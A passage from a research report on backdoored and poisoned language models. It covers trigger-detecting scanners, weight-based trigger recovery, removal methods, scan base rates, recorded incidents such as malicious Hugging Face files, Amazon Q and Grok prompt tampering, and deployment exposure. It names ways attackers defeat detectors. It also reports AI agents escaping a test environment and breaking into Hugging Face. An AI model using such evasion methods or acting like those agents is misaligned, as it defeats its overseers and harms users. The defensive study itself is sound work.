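
In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a scanner that tries to get those first examples out of the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, base it on three signatures of a poisoned model:

- **Leaked training data.** Poisoned models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. Given only the formatting markers that come before a user's message, they often write out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.
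- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens are strongly linked to each other, while the rest of the prompt is only weakly linked to them. The output also becomes more predictable.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Because an incomplete trigger often works, the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact one.

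The scanner generates 510 outputs with different settings and looks for strings that recur in them, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It scores these strings by their effect on attention, predictability and the model's usual answers. It then tests the ten highest-scoring strings and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It downloaded two of them from Hugging Face and poisoned the rest itself. The scanner caught 36 (88%) of the 41 models that responded to the trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that responded with vulnerable code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

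None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. Microsoft describes this as a low false-positive rate, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service. It works best when the payload is a fixed text. Its last step requires a way to measure the payload, and the team used a similarity score for fixed text and a security scanner for code. A political slant would need its own measure. Microsoft says that its scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and that the team has not tried it on models that process images or sound.

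Triggers that depend on a topic are a bigger gap, since they are the most useful kind for propaganda. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test checked only whether a poisoned model leaks its trigger, and it used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner. Still, a scanner can't score a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

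Triggers can be hard to find even when the harmful behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a statement about the year, from the harmful behaviour alone. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This imprecision is a weakness for attackers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that they could correct it by training a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

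### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar showed in November 2026 that a defender can sometimes identify a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the base model from which someone made the suspect, plus at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. It has three steps:

1. Subtract a clean model's weights from the suspect's. For one weight matrix, call the difference Δ*W*.
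2. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, take the vector *x*<sub>*k*</sub> that represents the token when it reaches that layer of the base model. The length of Δ*W* *x*<sub>*k*</sub> measures how differently the two models' layers respond to the token. Averaging over the layer's input matrices gives a score *σ*(*k*).
3. Compare this score with the scores from pairs of clean models, which have mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*), by calculating *z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*). The token with the highest *z* in any of the early layers is the suspected piece of the trigger.

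Without the comparison in the last step, the scores mostly reflect the base model, and two unrelated clean versions rank tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78).

In all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result, the top token was part of the real trigger. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched, the method still worked in 12 of 14 models. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for differences in how much training had changed each one.

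An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar placed backdoors in deeper layers and filled the early ones with harmless changes, and the method then failed on all 16 models. In another attack, training penalised the signal that the method measures. The method had recovered the trigger in two out of two cases without the penalty, but recovered it in none at any penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of these models, so a better way of combining the layers might recover it.

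The models in the main result have fewer than 400 million parameters, and it is doubtful that the method would work on much larger ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

### Triggers that use normal circuits

Some detectors look for unusual activity inside a model, which works only if a backdoor uses different parts of the model from those used in normal operation. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, tested whether this is true in Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French or German.

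In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger. They did the same for ordinary French and German text. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six of the ten heads were the same, far more than the almost zero overlap expected by chance. The backdoor seems to use the parts that the model already uses to choose a language. It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors do this too.

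In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier trained to recognise French inside the model labelled the triggered text as English through much of the network's later half, although the signal to switch was already there. The signal became visible again only near the end. Disrupting it at any layer stopped the switch but also damaged the model's other abilities.

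A defender who already has triggered prompts is in a better position. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar experiments in which internal features could be used to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. In 2022, IARPA added removal to the programme's aims. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

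Analysing weights was fast and worked best on small models for which clean reference models existed, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces the suspicious behaviour, was "arguably the most successful approach" but needed far more computing power. Detectors built for images needed a lot of extra work to handle language.

The programme found that clean models can have "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A scanner that finds a natural trojan has found a real weakness that nobody planted deliberately.

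Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. This seems too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, since Microsoft's scanner, published a few weeks later, can use leaked training data to narrow the search. The judgement still fits the evidence for topics and other abstract triggers.

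### Removing a backdoor

Finding a trigger does not always let the operator remove the backdoor. The operator can block a trigger that is one fixed word, but a style or topic has too many variations to block them all. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors but could not be sure that they had removed them completely. The simplest remedy is to discard the model and get a clean copy from a trusted source, if there is one.

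Defenders can also remove a trigger without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85<sup>3</sup>), so the user repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user never has the program add *x* and *y* directly.

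The same approach works for a model that predicts a number when the true relationship is close to a straight line. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender chooses two random inputs that lie on a line with it, gets the model's predictions for those two, and extends the line through those predictions to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, but small errors in the model's predictions can grow considerably.

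Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. The guarantees hold even if the backdoor is undetectable, but only if the correct answers follow one of these patterns. No such pattern is known for the tasks people give to chatbots and coding agents, so this method can't yet clean a language model.

With agents, a defender can instead try to block the harmful action itself. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out login credentials only when the date it receives is in 2026. It also describes defences that inspect each tool call. As the earlier customer-service experiment showed, such checks can miss harmful actions that resemble an agent's normal work.

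### What a scan result means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when poisoned models are rare. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 models on a hub are poisoned, and a scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 poisoned models and 1,000 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

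Fewer than one in 100 flagged models is poisoned. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Microsoft's team tested 13 clean models, but researchers would need to test roughly 33,000 without a false alarm to show that a scanner meets this rate.

A hub could still use such a scanner if it supplied a candidate trigger to test for each model it flagged. At half an hour per model, checking all the flagged models would take about 500 hours. Natural trojans would complicate this work, because a candidate trigger may change a model's behaviour even if nobody planted it.

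A flagged model is much more likely to be poisoned if there was already reason to suspect it. If a model comes from a hijacked account and has a 10% chance of being poisoned, a flag from the same scanner raises that chance to about 91%.

The same reasoning applies to the scarcity of known cases. Suppose hubs and users scan a tenth of all models, half of the backdoors in circulation are of a kind the scanner can find, and it detects 90% of those. Each poisoned model then has a 4.5% chance of discovery. The chance of finding none would be 0.955<sup>10</sup>, or about 63%, if there were ten poisoned models, and about 1% if there were 100. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence against 100 poisoned models but weak evidence against ten. User reports of accidental activations would raise the chance of discovery, while topic triggers and backdoors designed to evade known scanners would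 lower it.

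## Recorded incidents: what has happened outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no backdoor in a model's weights is publicly known to have caused harm outside research. The closest to a suspected case is the insecure code that some Chinese models write for certain customers, but nobody has shown that it is deliberate or that an attacker has used it. The recorded attacks mostly involve malware in model files, compromised software around models, and changes to a chatbot's instructions.

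### Exercises and real attacks in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The table gives five ratings from the July 2026 edition, MITRE ATLAS (2026).

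| Technique | Rating |
|---|---|
| Poisoning a model's weights | Demonstrated |
| Altering a chat template or similar packaged instructions | Demonstrated |
| Hiding malware in a model file | Realized |
| Poisoning training data | Realized |
| Poisoning a tool that AI agents use | Realized |

The first and fourth ratings are consistent, even though poisoned data produces poisoned weights, because the training-data category is broad. It includes manipulating the feedback a model learns from, and it doesn't require a trigger. One case in the catalogue is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users got it to post racist abuse within a day of its launch, and Microsoft shut it down. The damage was real but visible to anyone. The Pravda network may be a more recent attempt to poison training data, though its effect on trained models is unproven.

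PromptRiskDB's *Poison AI Model*, a page that republishes MITRE's data, lists three cases of poisoned weights, all from 2023 and all marked as exercises. One is PoisonGPT. In another, a security researcher created Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real organisations. Employees mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join, and the researcher could then replace any model they uploaded.

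In the third case, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 registries of packaged software exposed on the internet, containing over 1,000 different AI models. About 70% of the registries let outsiders change their contents. An attacker could have replaced a model that a company was already using, without persuading anyone to adopt a new one, though the findings don't show that this happened.

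### Malware in model files

Pickle files, which Python developers have long used to save models, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code of this kind. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. JFrog suspected that a researcher had made that model, and it identified no victims.

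Hugging Face checks these files with picklescan, which looks for dangerous instructions. In 2025, the company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past it. The uploader had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, so picklescan missed the malware inside, according to the security blog Hive Security. The unusual format also stopped the models from loading properly, but the malware could run before loading failed.

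*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes another evasion, from March 2026, that used an outdated file format. Researchers found the file after it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not finished its check. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained no real weights, so anyone who tried to use it as a language model would have noticed that something was wrong, but a poisoned model would give its user no such warning.

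People may still be able to download a file after a scanner flags it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files that looked like an adapter but searched the victim's machine for sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the files as unsafe, but they were still publicly available when Ali reported them in May. The page's name included the word "test", so this too may have been someone's experiment. Download counts don't show how many people such files harmed, because researchers and automated scanners also download them.

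The most visible case began after OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter in April 2026. In early May, attackers copied its description to a Hugging Face page under a similar name and told visitors to run an extra script, which stole data from their machines. The page topped the site's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The security company HiddenLayer identified the malware on 7 May, and Hugging Face disabled the page. HiddenLayer also found six more pages with the same malicious script, some imitating DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models, according to PrivacySavvy's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours*.

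The number of victims is unknown. The news site Claw Times reports that most of the likes came from accounts that appeared to be automatically generated, and that the download count may also have been inflated. The case is therefore poor evidence of how many people would adopt a poisoned model, but it shows that an attacker can fake the popularity that people use to judge whether a model is safe.

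Developers can avoid malware of this kind by using safetensors, a file format that stores a model's weights without any code. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

### Compromised coding tools and packages

In July 2025, an attacker altered Amazon Q, a coding assistant, by adding an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Its source code was public, and an access token with too many permissions let the attacker change it. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July, in an extension that people had installed more than 950,000 times.

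Amazon replaced that version about a week later, after security researchers reported the problem. It said that a formatting error had prevented the instruction from running and that no customers were affected. The number of people who installed the altered version is not public.

The damage the Amazon attacker intended resembles one of the payloads that Syros and colleagues trained into coding agents with about 1,200 poisoned examples, but the attacker needed only a short passage of English. Someone who can already change an assistant's software has little reason to poison its model, unless the attack has to stay hidden from people who read the code. Attackers have easier methods, which may be one reason why there are no confirmed cases of harm from poisoned weights.

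The Miasma worm used AI coding tools to spread ordinary malware. In June 2026, it reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories (online project folders) on GitHub. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* says that a developer only had to download an affected project and open it in an AI coding agent for the worm to run. The worm stole passwords and access keys for cloud services and code platforms, then used them to copy itself into every project the victim could edit.

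The attackers probably got in with credentials they had stolen from Microsoft a month earlier, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026). Paul McCarty, a security researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026), noted that both attacks centred on the same Microsoft project. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious software, reported that GitHub contained the June attack within 105 seconds, but if McCarty is right, the attackers may have had access for weeks. Microsoft notified affected customers and restored the repositories after a review, but the harm to people who had downloaded the projects is unclear.

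Miasma had already infected more than 90 versions of software packages from Red Hat, which sells Linux software. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) explains that it spread through Red Hat's normal publishing process, so the infected packages carried genuine digital signatures. MITRE recommends signing AI model files too. A signature can show that nobody altered a file after its publisher signed it, but an attacker who controls the publishing process can get a poisoned model signed.

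One of the disabled Microsoft repositories was for fine-tuning language models. Someone able to edit such a project could change the training scripts or data that other developers copy, although there is no sign that Miasma did so. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects software to language models, and may have exposed 500,000 credentials. Meta paused AI data work because the breach had put training secrets at risk.

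Agents can also be compromised through the tools they connect to. MITRE rates poisoned tools as "realized", a rating that covers a case where an email tool for agents sent users' private messages to an attacker. As with Amazon Q, the attack did not require a poisoned model.

### Changed instructions in Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed the same day, and the replies had stopped by the next day. xAI did not name the person responsible. It is unknown how many people saw the replies or whether the replies affected their opinions.

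The Grok incident is the clearest real example of someone slanting a widely used chatbot on one subject. It was easy to catch because Grok made the claim in unrelated conversations, like a backdoor that often triggers on the wrong inputs. If Grok had made the claim only when people asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted longer.

An earlier change to Grok was narrower. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If someone had trained the same slant into the weights, users would have had no instruction to find, and xAI could not have fixed the problem by editing a few lines of text.

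### Altered chat templates: a demonstration

Pillar Security, a company that sells protection against altered chat templates, first demonstrated the attack on one model in July 2025. It then worked with researchers at Fujitsu on the 18-model experiment described earlier, which involved about 72,000 queries. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) gives further details.

The team tested two payloads. The first made the model give plausible wrong answers, such as saying that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when his father wanted him to become a priest. The second payload made the model include a link chosen by the attacker, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The team repeated the main tests in four inference engines, the programs that run a model, and the results varied by less than 5%. Models that were better at following instructions also tended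 to be more vulnerable, because they followed the hidden instructions too.

Hugging Face's scans missed the altered files, probably because a chat template can do harm without breaking into the computer. It only has to add text to a conversation, which is its normal function.

Fogel reports no real attacks and says it is still unknown how common altered templates are, though it should be possible to find out because templates are readable text. Fogel reports that Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, about 2,600 of which had distinct templates. At ten minutes per template, one person could read those in about 430 hours. Users can also compare a downloaded template with the original developer's version, and Pillar has released a free scanner that looks for suspicious instructions.

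### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An attacker with enough access to a model hub like Hugging Face could replace the weights of models that many people already trust, so the break-in raised the question of whether the agents had altered any models.

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. Those systems process datasets that people upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on a company machine. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face detected them with software that uses language models to find suspicious activity in the company's security logs.

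Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. The company also checked its published software and found it clean. A fuller report followed on 27 July. According to the summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. They also gained permission to change some files, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its released software.

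The available evidence therefore suggests that the agents did not alter any hosted model. That evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face's own investigation, and the company made its statement about public models only three days after cutting off the agents' access. Anyone who downloaded a model before the break-in can check independently whether it was changed by comparing that copy with the current one. The agents also appear to have been looking for material related to their test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a human attacker with the same access would do.

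### Why a real case could be missing from the records

The recorded incidents came to light in ways that would often fail for a backdoor in the weights.

| Incident | How people could detect it | Whether this would reveal a backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in model files | Scanning for harmful code | No, because the weights contain no code |
| Amazon Q | Reading the source code | No, because the source code would be unchanged |
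| Grok | Noticing answers on the wrong subject | Only if the backdoor often misfired |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Spotting unusual activity in security logs | Only if the attacker broke in to plant it |

Victims of a poisoned model may see the damage without learning its cause. Scanners can detect some simple backdoors, so Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* overstates the difficulty when it describes the difference between a clean model and a backdoored one as a subtle change in numbers that is nearly impossible to spot. But few companies are likely to run a scanner after a mistake that looks ordinary.

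Companies that find a backdoor may not disclose it. Disclosure could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits, and laws on reporting data breaches may not apply if no personal data leaked. MITRE's catalogue depends partly on what organisations are willing to share. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies for their contributions, including banks, technology companies and security firms. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so reported attacks appear in it sooner, but attacks that nobody reports are still missing.

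Security companies have the opposite incentive, because the first to find a poisoned model that had harmed a real customer would get a great deal of attention. Several already search public hubs for malicious files. That they have reported no such case is some evidence that crude, widely distributed backdoors are rare. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors aimed at a single organisation are rare, especially in models that were never on a public hub.

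The records can also make the threat look larger than it is. Vice's article about PoisonGPT appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, although the article calls the model a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Mada writes that model poisoning "has already happened in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as the example. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* counts the publication of malicious models and agent tools as data poisoning, while acknowledging that this overlaps with attacks on ordinary software. A count based on such a broad category could include many attacks in which nobody had changed what a model learned.

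Confirming a real case would take evidence that many companies don't keep. Suppose a bank's AI assistant inserts the wrong account number into a payment. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, the full input and the output. They would have to reproduce the error with the suspected trigger and show that it is much rarer without the trigger or in a clean copy of the model. To rule out an accidental flaw, they would also need evidence about who altered the model. If the bank used an online service whose provider has since replaced the model, the investigation might be impossible.

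## Which deployments are most exposed: usage data and a worked estimate

There is no confirmed case of harm from a backdoor in a model's weights, so any estimate of which deployments are most exposed has to be based on how organisations get their models and what they let the models do. Five factors matter most: how much control the organisation has over where its model comes from, how easily a trigger can reach the model, what the model is authorised to do, how well people or software check its output, and how many users share the model. On these factors, coding agents look most exposed to sabotage and public chatbots to slanted answers.

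### Who uses open-weight models

Anyone can alter and republish an open-weight model, so the use of these models gives a rough idea of how many organisations could end up running a poisoned one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. Between November 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models had 723 million.

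Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. They include every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, but a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the size used in most poisoning experiments.

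Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August, or about 500 million a month, compared with the 154 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Part of the difference may be real growth, but the newer figure may also cover more models or download sites.

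Scientists also use open-weight models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research. Papers that used only one family of models are the most useful here, because the model is more likely to be a research tool than the thing under study. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. After adjustment for research field and date, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. If researchers used a slanted model to classify texts or extract data, many papers could be wrong in the same direction.

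The best evidence on commercial use comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what three companies told them:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
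- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Fortune (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models. Another Fortune (2026) article lists the industrial company Siemens among firms experimenting with these models. *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion piece in Yicai Global, reports that Thomson Reuters built a model on Qwen and that the legal AI company Harvey built one on Moonshot's Kimi K3. All these companies depend on weights that somebody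 else trained, though none of this suggests that the models are poisoned.

Customers may not know which model they are using. The origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Spending records are little help in tracing these models, since Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

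The download counts also don't show how many users are hospitals, government offices or utilities. Over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified Hugging Face accounts, but an account doesn't show which models a company runs or what it lets them do.

### One base model, many descendants

Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of those it hosts, receive 49.6% of all downloads. About half of all hosted models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

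Developers also tend to start from the same base models. According to Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives (models others had made from it) and was gaining 180 to 210 a day. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Their count leaves out compressed copies and models with five or fewer downloads.

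The number of descendants is uncertain. Alibaba reports more than 300,000, but *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't document a parent. Uploaders provide that information voluntarily, and nobody checks it.

A flaw in one popular base model could therefore spread widely. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces a model whose files could run harmful code when loaded. It was used in 82 apps hosted on Hugging Face and in a separate automation product, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models. Security warnings appeared on the original model but not in these other places. Because the flaw was in the file format rather than the weights, the case shows how widely a model can be reused but not whether a backdoor would survive that reuse.

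Other weaknesses do pass from a base model to models derived from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research in which prompts designed to break a base model worked better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. It also notes that one backdoor detector relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. Missing records of a model's parentage therefore make a backdoor harder to trace and detect.

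Qwen's large share can overstate the danger, because Qwen is a family of more than 460 models. A backdoor in the weights of one would affect only that model and models derived from it, unless Alibaba reused the poisoned data to train others. Companies also spread their work over several suppliers. Airbnb, for example, uses 13 AI models, including Qwen, according to an article from the Lowy Institute.

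An attacker also has to choose between reach and ease of access. Anyone can upload a poisoned copy, but it will probably get fewer than 200 downloads. Poisoning a leading base model would require an insider, influence over its training data or control of the developer's account. Volunteers and small groups who compress and adapt other people's models offer a middle route. Hugging Face attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to developers without an institutional affiliation. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions, is the third-largest source of derivatives, so hijacking an account like it could reach many more people than creating a new one.

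### Whether a backdoor survives each developer's training

Three experiments measured how well a backdoor survives when a second developer fine-tunes the model on clean data.

| Study | The developer's training | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor designed to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Two stages of training for coding agents | Works on 7–20% of triggered inputs | Works on 22–76% |
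| Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | Several rounds on different tasks | Loses 50–70% of its effect | Keeps over 99% |
| *MetaBackdoor* (2026) | Sorting news articles by subject | Works about 40% of the time | Not tested |

The developer's ordinary tests may not detect a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, the backdoor made the model reveal its confidential instructions, but the model still sorted news articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model trained from a clean base.

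Whether a backdoor survives also depends on where the trigger appears. Zhan and colleagues usually put it at a random point in a coding task. When they moved it to the earliest possible point, the ordinary backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model worked only 2% of the time after both training stages, while the persistent version worked 42% of the time.

The attack on the largest model tested, which had 30 billion parameters, could be detected in a different way. The clean original solved 33.7% of a set of software problems, while the poisoned versions that the attacker would have released solved 6.7% and 5.3%. Any developer who compared them with the original would have rejected them. The same comparison would not have exposed the attack on the two smaller models, because their clean versions solved none of the problems.

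It is unclear how much of a backdoor would survive in a model several generations down. If each developer's training cut the success rate to a fifth of its previous level, a backdoor that started at 100% would work 4% of the time after two generations. But in the coding-agent experiment, nearly all of the loss came in the first stage rather than the second, so the losses may level off. Many descendants are compressed copies that nobody has trained further, and these would probably keep most of the backdoor. By contrast, Anysphere gave Composer 2 continued pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, which is far more training than any of these experiments included.

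### Six settings compared

The table applies the five factors to six kinds of deployment. Most entries describe a typical case, and individual organisations can differ widely. The last column lists the data needed for a firmer ranking.

| Setting | Control over the model's origin | How a trigger arrives | Authority to act | Review | Users per model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | High for the provider, which usually trains the model, though partly on web text | Users ask about the topic | Low if it only answers questions | Users, who may have nothing to compare the answer with | Up to hundreds of millions | How many questions concern a given topic |
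| Coding agents | Often low, because the base model may come from another company | Files in other people's projects | High, often with all the developer's permissions | From approval of every command to none | Many developers | How often reviewers catch a payload |
| Self-hosted models in firms and government | Low for a downloaded model | Emails, support tickets and documents | From writing summaries to making payments | Varies by task | One organisation, though others may run the same weights | Use in government, and the tasks models perform |
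| Health care | Low if a supplier chooses the model | A drug or disease named in a patient's record | Usually limited to advice | Clinicians, who may be short of time | One hospital or all of a supplier's customers | How many hospitals use such models, and for what |
| Industrial control | Low if the model comes built into equipment | Sensor readings or plant documents | Low where operators follow official guidance | Operators, alarms and separate safety systems | One plant or all of a supplier's customers | How many utilities use AI and follow the guidance |
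| Robots | Low where parts come from several suppliers | A spoken phrase, an object or a movement | Physical movement | Safety systems, with little time for a person to step in | One robot or a whole fleet | How many robots run language or vision models |

The effect of each factor depends on the others, so adding up scores would be misleading. A poisoned model that can only write summaries for a careful reader may do little harm even if triggers reach it every day. Coding agents rank first for sabotage because a stranger can put a trigger in a public project, the agent will read it while working, and the agent can then run a command immediately.

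Self-hosted models are nearly as exposed when a company lets them use tools. Rare triggers can also come up often if the models handle a lot of text. If one in every 100,000 of Airbnb's exchanges happened to activate a backdoor, that would be about 290 activations a year at 80,000 exchanges a day. A government can gain control over a model's origin by funding its own, and Hugging Face describes South Korean and Swiss programmes that do this.

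Health care is hard to rank. A patient's record can contain the trigger without further action by the attacker, and one wrong drug recommendation can be fatal. But a clinician normally decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the supplier may have tested the model on this kind of question. Health care would rank higher if hospitals began letting models place orders without approval.

An attack on industrial control could do the most damage, but attackers face more obstacles there than in the other settings. Official guidance recommends keeping language models out of safety decisions, and separate alarms and interlocks can stop many errors. A plant that ignores the guidance would be much more exposed. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects utilities to choose cheaper products despite the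 security risk. His prediction doesn't show how many utilities use these models now.

Training data may be the fastest-growing point of entry for attacks on robots. The number of robotics datasets on Hugging Face rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, making robotics the site's largest dataset category. In the robot-arm experiments, poisoning 1% of the demonstrations was enough to create a backdoor, and a developer who combines recordings from many strangers can't easily check them all. However, more datasets don't necessarily mean more robots in use, and an attacker usually has to get close to a robot to trigger a backdoor.

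### An estimate for sabotage

Suppose an attacker publishes a poisoned coding model and waits for someone to use it. The expected number of deployments in which a harmful action gets past review is

*N* = *D* × *p* × *t* × *s* × *m*

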